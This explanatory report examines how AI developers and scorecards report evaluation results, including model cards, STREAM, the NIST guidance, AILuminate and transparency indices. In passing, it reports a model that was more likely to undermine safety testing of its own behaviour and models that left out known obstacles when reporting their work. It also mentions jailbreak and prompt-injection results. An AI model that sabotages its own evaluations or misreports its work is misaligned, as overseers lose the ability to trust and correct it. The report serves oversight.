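Mahule's interval for the 38.1% runs from 33.5% to 42.8%, almost exactly what the simple standard error formula gives for 412 independent claims. However, the claims come from 92 documents, four or five from each. If a developer that supports one claim well tends to support the others too, the true margin is wider. The gap between safety claims and the rest would probably remain, but reporting the percentages to one decimal place overstates their precision. The sample consists of Hugging Face cards and HELM reports, so the result may not apply to the long system cards of the largest developers.

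The *AI Transparency Atlas* took a cheaper approach, costing less than $3 in total, and measured how complete the documentation was for 50 models. For each model, its software searched the web for documentation on every item of a checklist. Three AI agents then labelled each item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label counted. Deceptive behaviour was the worst-covered item. It was worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 points for hallucinations and 116 for child safety, also out of 200 each.

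These scores need some caution. The paper reports no check of the agents' labels by people, and it describes a checklist of 23 items while its own table lists 36. It also places xAI, the developer of Grok, among the best providers at about 80%. Yet Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released months later, as the first Grok model with any extensive card. A developer can mention everything on a checklist and still provide little evidence for any of it. (The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on disclosure, partly avoids the problem by asking developers for information directly.)

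### A close reading of one card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined a single document in much more depth. It compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed the reporting but did not test the models. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested them at the time, because Anthropic had shut both down for every user in response to a US export-control directive.

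According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, large amounts of computing power, or configurations that the company does not sell. The card supports this, since Anthropic ran some tests on Fable 5 and others on Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Outsiders cannot substitute Fable for Mythos because Fable's safeguards pass requests on certain subjects to an older and weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* adds that Anthropic can adjust those safeguards at any time, so the same Fable test may give a different score a month later.

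Anthropic also wrote that it had clearly noted throughout which of the two models it tested. Two days after publication, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Two weeks after that, it corrected its description of a test called BenchCAD, which had included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests. An outsider who followed the original description could have got a different score without knowing why.

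Simula's more serious charge is that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, beneath reassuring headlines. Simula gives three examples, some more convincing than others.

The first concerns conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic starts the executive summary by saying that the models generally perform similarly to earlier ones, and two sentences later acknowledges "some regressions". The opening is soft, but the admission comes early, on the third page of the document. The remedy is a bigger concern for anyone who builds on the model. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) in its own chat product, claude.ai. A vendor that builds on the model writes its own system prompt, so it does not get that fix automatically.

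Simula reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection attacks. In its summary, Anthropic calls the model "broadly comparable" to two predecessors in this respect, places it between them on tests of coding and computer use, and highlights the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Both accounts can be true, because a score between two predecessors is a decline from one of them, and a model can set a record on one benchmark while doing worse on another. But someone who read only the summary would remember the record and might not realize that there had been a decline.

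Simula's third example is the strongest. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than earlier versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate its own behaviour. Anthropic's executive summary does not mention this. It describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview. The section on UK AISI's alignment tests begins on page 129. Simula's summary gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, and a rise from 1% to 7% would call for a very different response than a rise from 10% to 70%.

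Simula also criticises a safeguard that made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. According to a reader who quoted the original *System Card* on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's help with building rival large AI models and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic therefore disclosed the safeguard, but only to people who read the card. On 11 June, two days after publication, it replaced the safeguard with one that hands the request to an Opus model, and rewrote the description. Simula's complaint fits the first version much better than the second.

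The changelog also records a one-word change that matters when comparing cards. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in its executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September, it raised the risk to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A reader who compared that card with only the original June summary would have seen no change in the risk rating.

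Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and how its models compare with rivals, even though Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contaminated training data. OpenAI's latest card is more direct about bad news. Its overview lists a loss of resistance to jailbreaks and states that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

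### Reasons for withholding detail

Some information could help people do harm. A complete record of a biological weapons test would include the questions, the model's best answers and the experts' comments on what was missing. A working jailbreak could also be copied. This risk is a good reason to keep test items and transcripts private, but not to withhold the number of items, the margin of error or, in most cases, the score that would have counted as dangerous. It also does not clearly justify hiding a safeguard from the people it affects. Anthropic replaced its invisible limits with a different safeguard within two days, which suggests that it could manage without the secrecy.

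Publishing a test's questions and answers can lead to contamination, but a developer can still publish sample questions, the scoring rule and the precautions it took. Anthropic, for example, printed the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, so other testers can apply it too.

Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding details to judge from outside. The *AI Transparency Atlas* points out that detailed disclosure can reveal training methods, data sources and design choices to competitors, and OpenAI cited competition when it withheld such details about GPT-4. The argument is weaker for prompts and the number of attempts, which reveal little about how a company built its model. It is stronger for the testing software, or harness, because a good one can be a valuable product. But a developer that wants to protect its harness can also publish a score obtained with a public harness,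 as ARC Prize does for ARC-AGI-3.

Other omissions have practical causes. The *AI Transparency Atlas* notes that thorough documentation takes staff and money, and that the engineers, safety researchers and communications teams who hold the information often work separately. Readers usually cannot tell whether a company chose to withhold a missing detail or just never wrote it down.

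## Standards for reporting an evaluation

Many of the details missing from model cards are neither dangerous nor secret, and developers could have included them had they known readers needed them. Since 2025, several groups have drawn up lists of what to publish with a test result. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is one of the most detailed. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues work at research groups including METR and SecureBio, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

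### The 28 criteria

STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should find in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is about, the scores that would be strong evidence for or against it, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | The number and format of the items, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the replies, and how well the markers agreed |
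| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why the report has no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

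Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. For example, three apply only to human markers and three only to automated ones.

Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point if it also has all or most of the full-credit details. For the margin of error, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure. Full credit also requires the number of runs, and the interval must appear as text, in a table or on a clearly labelled graph. A report that gives the number of runs but no interval gets nothing, because extra details cannot make up for a missing minimum. McCaslin and colleagues included the half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. In their view, outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

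The information must be in the report itself, which spares readers a search through several documents. If a benchmark's designers published human scores in their paper, a developer gets no credit for those scores unless its report repeats them.

Some details could help an attacker, so a developer can black out the sensitive parts of a sample question. It can also omit a detail from the report without losing credit if it shares the detail with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement. How much the statement reassures a reader depends on its wording. "We received the prompts" confirms far less than "we reviewed the prompts and found that they drew out the model's best performance".

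### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two analysts independently assessed the report against each criterion and recorded their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and invited the companies' safety teams to comment. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three authors had also helped write STREAM, so the study does not show whether people who had not helped write it would apply it the same way.

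Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met in at least one. (There are 28 criteria if alternatives such as human and automated marking are counted separately.) These totals take the best result for each criterion across all three reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risks. Google DeepMind met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

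The developers often left out different information. For example, all three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, whose answer formats caused the problems described earlier. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google DeepMind's charts compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its capabilities had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest.

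None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

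These findings describe reports from spring 2025, all written before STREAM came out. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already becoming more detailed and called for similar studies of newer models.

### Deciding in advance what a score would mean

A developer that sees a worrying score can often find a reason to discount it. Preregistration makes this harder. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences use it to record their methods and predictions before they collect data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for AI evaluations too. In its guide, preregistration means that evaluators plan, review and approve their experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model for testing.

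McCaslin and colleagues give a sample entry for a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems. In it, a fictional developer and an outside party agree beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill. Choosing the right option is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that fails the test would probably fail at the work too, but a model that passes might still fail at it.

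A conclusion about risk usually depends on several tests, so the developer also needs a rule for combining them. In another sample entry, the model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is that it beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that attackers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.

According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" of this kind for internal use, and Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark. Neither had told readers which combination of results would have led to a different conclusion. Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons shows that this information was still missing in November 2026.

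Developers reasonably object to fixed rules because the science is young and a rule may look foolish within months. Reed and colleagues answer that a developer can publish an indicative set of results without binding itself to it. If the developer later changes its mind, readers can compare the original rule with its reasons for the change. STREAM requires even less. For full credit, a developer must say what would have changed its conclusion and whether it preregistered that interpretation. Read literally, this allows full credit for a developer that truthfully says it did not preregister.

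### Official guidance

STREAM covers one kind of danger, while NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents on any subject. NIST wrote the voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. The first part deals with objectives and the choice of benchmarks, and the second with running the tests. The third, on analysing and reporting the results, covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and making qualified claims.

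A qualified claim goes no further than the evidence. "Our agent handles refunds correctly 87% of the time" is unqualified. "Version 3.2 chose the right outcome in 87% of trials on 200 messages that we wrote" is qualified, and it lets the furniture shop's buyer ask who wrote the messages and whether the shop's customers write in the same way. (NIST AI 800-3, the report by Keller and colleagues, goes into the statistics in more depth.)

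NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It asked readers which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging. It does not appear to have published a final version, and the international network's July guide still links to the draft. In August, NIST invited comments on an evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon. In November, it opened a consultation, running until 22 February, on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI model's help than without it, and STREAM's first version does not fully cover them.

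The network's guide builds on the NIST draft. Its main addition is more specific advice on elicitation. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on a test and reports the score from the best one has partly fitted the prompt to the questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises evaluators to divide the test items into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
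- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator uses only for the final score.

The evaluator should record every change to the evaluation setup, including settings it tried and dropped, with the reason for each change and its effect. Readers can then see how many attempts it took to reach the reported setup.

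Dividing a small test in these proportions leaves few items for the final score. The furniture shop's vendor would have only about 50 of its 200 messages left, and the standard error of its 87% could be as high as 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for all 200. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets matters more. The vendor would do better to write extra messages for tuning and keep all 200 for the final run.

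The guide also recommends that evaluators name the host along with the model, because two companies can host the same model and deliver different performance. For example, one may have compressed the network to save memory, or may accept only shorter inputs. Evaluators should keep full logs and read some of them, especially those from failed runs. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, they should report this next to the score and discuss how it might affect the result.

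The network leaves the interpretation of results outside the guide's scope, so an evaluator could follow every step and still have no guidance on whether a score of 87% is good enough to let an agent pay out refunds. Tests of agents that use tools are also formally out of scope, although the network says many of the practices apply to them. The network does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

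### Audit Cards, EvalCards and Eval Factsheets

Three more proposals from 2025 have similar names but document different things. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. An evaluator would state its expertise and background, its access to the model, how it was chosen and paid, the scope and method of the test, and who reviewed the work. It would also explain its choices, assumptions and limitations. A buyer would find the card's list of changes that would make the result out of date especially useful, such as further training of the model or a new component in the system.

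Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 0.86. Scope scored fairly well at 1.25, but access and resources scored only 0.35, and "integrity", which covers how evaluators are chosen and paid, scored 0.15. Only three reports, all from model developers, included any information on integrity. Every report from an outside evaluator, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute, scored zero. Readers who valued those reports for their independence therefore couldn't verify it from the reports themselves, though the scores don't show that the evaluators were biased.

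Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards as short summaries of one model's results. For each score, the card names the benchmark, the metric and the type of prompt. It also lists the languages and types of input tested, any outside risk assessments, and a way to challenge a result. Their attempts to fill in the cards show why these fields matter. Qwen's developers said they had trained their model on 119 languages, but Dhar and colleagues had to look through the cited benchmarks to find out which languages had been tested, and found 63. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric for any of them. OLMo 2's only safety score was an average over six datasets, which could hide a poor result on one of them.

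*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, sets out 27 questions for describing a test rather than a model's result on it. The questions cover who made the test and why, what it measures, where its data come from, how it is marked, and what evidence there is that it is valid and reliable. The paper distinguishes tests that help developers improve a model from tests that help buyers choose one. Developers want quick results and detailed errors, whereas buyers need tasks that resemble the intended use. A benchmark's makers could fill in the factsheet once, and everyone who reports a score on the benchmark could link to it.

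| Format | What one record covers | Example of a question it could answer for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A test of one model, with the developer's conclusions | What score would have changed the conclusion? |
| Audit Card | A test and the people who ran it | Who paid the laboratory? |
| EvalCard | One model's results on many benchmarks | Did anyone test it in Polish? |
| Eval Factsheet | One test, whichever models take it | Who wrote the answer key? |

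### One result, rewritten

The vendor's sheet gives its result in one line: "87% on our refund test". STREAM's first version is about weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to suit other subjects. A fuller entry, which borrows from STREAM, the network's guide and Audit Cards, might read like this (all the new details are invented):

> This test measures whether our agent chooses the right outcome for a customer's message: refund, no refund or pass to a human. It does not cover fraud or rude replies. We ran it on 3 March 2026 on version 3.2, with the model, instructions and tools that customers get. Two members of our support team wrote 200 messages, 120 about deliveries and 80 about refunds, and two colleagues checked the answers separately. A typical message is: "My sofa came with a torn seat 40 days ago. Can I have my money back?" The agent should pass this to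 a human, because the 30-day limit has expired but the sofa was faulty. We adjusted the agent's instructions using 150 other messages, and did not run it on these 200 until the final test. The agent answered each message five times and was right in 87% of trials (95% confidence interval: 83% to 91%). It scored 98% on deliveries (96% to 100%) and 70.5% on refunds (62% to 79%). Six experienced support workers averaged 94% on the same refund messages, using the same order records. Before the test, we announced on our website that we would recommend human approval for every refund if the agent scored below 90% on refunds, and we now recommend it. We paid for the test and ran it ourselves, and nobody outside the company has checked it. The result no longer applies if we change the model, the instructions or the refund rules.

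The overall score is still 87%, but the shop now knows that the agent gets nearly three in ten refund trials wrong. The sample message also shows that the test includes awkward cases. The interval for refunds is wide because it is based on only 80 messages, but even its upper end is far below the human score and below the vendor's cut-off.

The rewritten entry is still a first-party claim. The vendor could have invented the support workers, or run the test three times and reported only the best result. But the vendor has now made specific statements that a customer could ask it to prove or hold it to in a contract.

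### Cost, uptake and box-ticking

The vendor already knows most of what the new entry contains and could write it down in an hour. The second check of the answers, the extra messages and the human comparison take more work, and they cost far more in the weapons field. One of STREAM's sample entries has 15 specialists with PhDs, each allowed up to eight hours at $200 an hour, or as much as $24,000 for a single test before bonuses. A developer can skip the human comparison if it explains why and gives readers another point of reference. McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and they supply a three-page template. They also acknowledge that developers tend to write these reports on tight commercial schedules, which can leave too little time for even a few sentences per criterion.

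None of the formats is compulsory, and the worked examples come mostly from the people who proposed them. Dhar and colleagues filled in their own three cards, and Bordes and colleagues tried their questions on three well-known benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues say their format's usefulness has yet to be established, and call for studies that measure the effort of writing a card and how well readers understand it. The number of formats is also an obstacle, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a different project from EvalCards, has since added another. Many formats include the same basic facts, such as the benchmark, the prompts and the scoring rule, so a developer could record these once and reuse them. But even wide use would not guarantee a common format, since model cards are widely used and their section names still vary.

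A checklist can also encourage developers to do just enough to tick each box. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether it describes the question-writers' experience. They also had five people score two reports with a near-final version of the checklist, then clarified its wording.

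Under STREAM, a developer can earn full credit on several criteria by explaining why it did not do something, such as check an automated marker against human experts or test the model under other conditions. Staufer and colleagues score in the same way, so a report gets full marks for review if it says that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. The rule makes sense for a standard that measures openness, because a reader who knows that nobody checked the marking can discount the score. It becomes a problem if someone presents the total points as a measure of quality, since a badly designed test with a frank report could then outscore a good test with a brief one. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

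## How scorecards turn evidence into grades

The furniture shop's folder includes a "B+" from a rating site. Before using it, the buyer has to find out whether the site graded how much the vendor discloses, how well the vendor manages risk, or how the vendor's agent behaves in tests.

Well-known AI scorecards rate different things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on disclosure. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies on how they manage risk. AILuminate, run by the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on their replies to hazardous prompts. OpenAI uses its Preparedness classifications to label how dangerous its own models' abilities could be.

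| Scorecard | Evidence | How the parts combine | Company's chance to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Companies' own reports, or a search of public documents | One point for each of 100 items | Can contest a draft score and disclose more | 0 to 100 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Public documents, outside benchmarks and a survey | Experts' grades, averaged over six areas | Can answer the survey | A+ to F |
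| AILuminate, newest part October 2026 | Replies to thousands of prompts | Share of bad replies, compared with a reference system | Can query the grade | Poor to Excellent |
| Preparedness classifications, latest November 2026 | OpenAI's own tests and some by outsiders | None, since each area keeps its own label | OpenAI is the grader | "High", "Critical" or neither |

### How much a company discloses

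The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23 developers and scored 13. Seven of the 13 filled in a report on all 100 indicators. For the other six, the researchers and an AI agent searched public documents.

Each indicator is a question about disclosure, on which a company earns one point or none. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then received their draft scores and had a week to reply. After many emails and meetings, the final scores were 9.71 points higher on average, and AI21 Labs' score had risen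 by 19 points.

The total is a plain sum, so every indicator has the same weight. Publishing an organisation chart earns a developer one point, the same as explaining how it numbers and retires versions of its model, which would help the shop work out whether an old test result still applies. Twelve indicators cover ways of acquiring training data, but only one covers contamination, and none of the 13 companies earned that point. Twelve of the companies published capability tests, but only two also published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them.

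Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what it reveals. They can earn some points even for disclosing that they lack a piece of information, if they name the supplier that has it. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, but that score is not evidence that its Granite 3.3 model behaves well.

### Why 58 and 40 are hard to compare

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two averages are based on different indicators and different companies. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically optimised the model for in the later stages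 of training. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore score lower in 2025.

Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and all scored below the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies average about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall from the 2024 average of 58. The remaining gap between 58 and 49 also does not compare the same companies, because five of the 14 scored in 2024 are missing from the 2025 edition.

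Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, while IBM and Writer scored much higher. Amazon's two-point fall and Google's six-point fall could easily come from the new indicators, but Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is harder to explain that way. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta did not release a technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions that it had reported a year earlier.

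Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. The company prepared its own report for the index in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to rely on what they could find themselves. Some companies did become less open, but measuring by how much would require applying the same indicators to both years.

### How a company manages risk

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It includes public documents, news reports, results on outside safety benchmarks, and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

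Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, with each expert grading only the areas they knew. They used written performance standards and did not grade on a curve. The institute set no fixed weights within an area, so one expert could base a governance grade mainly on whistleblower protection and another on the company's legal structure. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area (an A counts as 4.0, a C+ as 2.3 and an F as 0) and then averaged the six area grades.

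Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. These letters fit rounding down, where a company gets the highest grade whose value it has reached. OpenAI therefore missed a C+, its grade in the previous edition, by 0.02. If five experts graded each area, raising a single grade from C to C+ would add 0.01 to the overall score (0.3 divided by five experts and then by six areas), so two such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the experts agreed.

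Each area makes up a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Governance has four and information sharing has ten, so if the experts weighed the indicators within each area equally, one governance indicator would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. Existential safety, which concerns companies' plans for systems that could match or exceed human abilities, counts as much as any other area, and no company scored above a D+ in it. The public has good reason to care about those plans, but they are of little use for choosing a refund agent.

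Some indicators measure policy positions. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that manages today's risks well could still lose credit for opposing such a ban.

Companies can contribute through the survey, but the institute's description of its method doesn't mention any stage at which they see or contest draft grades. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. When a company publishes little, the experts often can't tell whether its practices are poor or it has just not disclosed them.

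### How a model behaves in tests

AILuminate grades the replies themselves. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official safety test sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in each language. There are 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, which include violent crime, privacy violations and unqualified medical or financial advice. A group of AI models judges whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules. The share of replies that do so is the violation rate, and the grade depends mostly on this ratio:

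relative score = chatbot's violation rate ÷ reference system's violation rate

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the newest part of AILuminate, tests chatbots both with and without jailbreaks. It uses the thresholds in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives the percentages from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an earlier draft.

| Grade | Rule in the October 2026 edition | Violation rate in the earlier draft |
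|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more | Above 46.3% |

The percentages in the draft imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A chatbot that gave a forbidden reply to one prompt in five would therefore have earned a "Good". If the reference system had been safer, with a rate of 5%, the same chatbot would have had four times the reference rate and earned a "Poor". These percentages apply only to the draft, but the grades in every edition depend on the reference system in the same way.

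MLCommons has also changed how it chooses the reference. For the first edition, it combined the two safest models from a group of publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For the October edition, it used the second-best accessible system in the test without jailbreaks. It applies the same reference with and without jailbreaks, so a chatbot's two grades are directly comparable. But "Good" may be a higher or lower standard in one edition than in another. MLCommons describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level given the state of the art, so the standard depends on what other models achieve rather than on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

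Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which in the safety test is 12 violations in 12,000 replies. With so many prompts, sampling error is small, but the AI models that mark the replies also make mistakes. MLCommons tuned them mainly to avoid missing violations, which makes some false alarms likely. If they wrongly flagged one safe reply in 900, a perfectly safe chatbot would miss the top grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first edition's results for 15 systems, none of which was graded "Excellent".

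A company that disagrees with its grade can ask MLCommons to look into it. MLCommons does not show the company the hidden prompts its system failed, because the company could then train on them. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts from the same pool, but asks developers not to train on them.

The test leaves out much that the furniture shop needs to know. Each conversation is one prompt and one reply, so the test doesn't cover an agent that asks for an order number and then pays out money. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could in principle be graded "Excellent". The grade applies to one complete system, and a system with changed instructions or filters counts as a different one. Mistral's small model Ministral 8B, for example, earned "Fair" by itself and "Good" with software that screened its replies. A vendor therefore can't use a model's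 grade as the grade for an agent built on that model.

### How a developer classifies its own model

In its system card, OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework classifications separately to each of the three risk areas. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

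OpenAI bases its label on the capability tests in the card, but has not published a formula that turns their scores into a label. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can override. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override, make its thresholds measurable and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

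OpenAI does not average the labels, so a low label in biology cannot offset a high one in cybersecurity. A company that grades itself has a reason to be lenient, since a higher label calls for stronger safeguards, but OpenAI did give GPT-6.2 Astra its most severe label for cybersecurity.

These labels do not account for the safeguards around a model, though buyers can easily misread them as safety grades. A weaker, unlabelled model could be more dangerous in use than a labelled one if its developer had added no safeguards.

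### What the weights decide

Any scorecard that combines different measures needs weights, and these can determine the winner. Suppose a rating site gives Company A 90 for its tests and 40 for its governance, and gives Company B 60 and 75. Company B wins by 67.5 to 65 if the two scores count equally, but Company A wins by 70 to 66 if tests make up 60% of the grade.

| Weight of tests / governance | Company A | Company B | Leader |
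|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 65 | 67.5 | B |
| 70 / 30 | 75 | 64.5 | A |

A site that weights governance and tests equally would reverse its ranking if it moved four percentage points of weight from governance to tests, bringing tests to about 54% of the total. A plain average is also a choice of weights. When every indicator is worth one point, the number of indicators on each topic determines that topic's weight.

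Averaging also lets a high score make up for a low one. If the site graded each company by its lower score instead, B would win by 60 to 40 whatever the weights. That rule makes more sense when one failure is enough to cause serious harm. For example, a shop would reject an agent that reveals customers' addresses even if its vendor had an excellent whistleblowing policy.

Changes to a composite index can reorder real models too. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that the model lost that place the following week, when Artificial Analysis updated the index.

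The right weights for combining scores into a grade depend on what the reader cares about, so no test can determine them. A shop choosing an AI system to handle refunds, for example, should ask the rating site for the separate scores behind a B+ and decide which ones matter for that job.

### Arguments for and against grades

Grades attract more attention than a 300-page system card. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the institute's ranking in a few lines, along with its finding that companies had weakened their commitments. Grades also allow a rough comparison between companies that publish different tests, a comparison Campsie and colleagues found difficult to make from the cards. MLCommons (2026) argues that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 cover procedures but do not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk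 is acceptable. It plans a simple risk label for executives and buyers without technical training.

Supporters also hope that grades will push companies to improve. MLCommons gives the example of car safety ratings. After these were introduced, five-star cars went from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86%. This suggests that carmakers worked to earn the stars, although accident figures would be better evidence that the cars became safer. The comparison suits AILuminate better than the two company indices, because AILuminate tests the product itself, as crash testers do, while the indices depend heavily on what companies write about their own products.

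One objection to scorecards is that their scores can look more precise than they are. The Future of Life Institute reports scores to two decimal places without showing how far its experts disagreed. On the transparency index, DeepSeek scored 32 and Meta 31, a difference of one indicator, but the two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. A difference that small is not a good reason to choose one developer over another. Partly for reasons like these, some projects, such as *Evaluation Cards*, give no grades.

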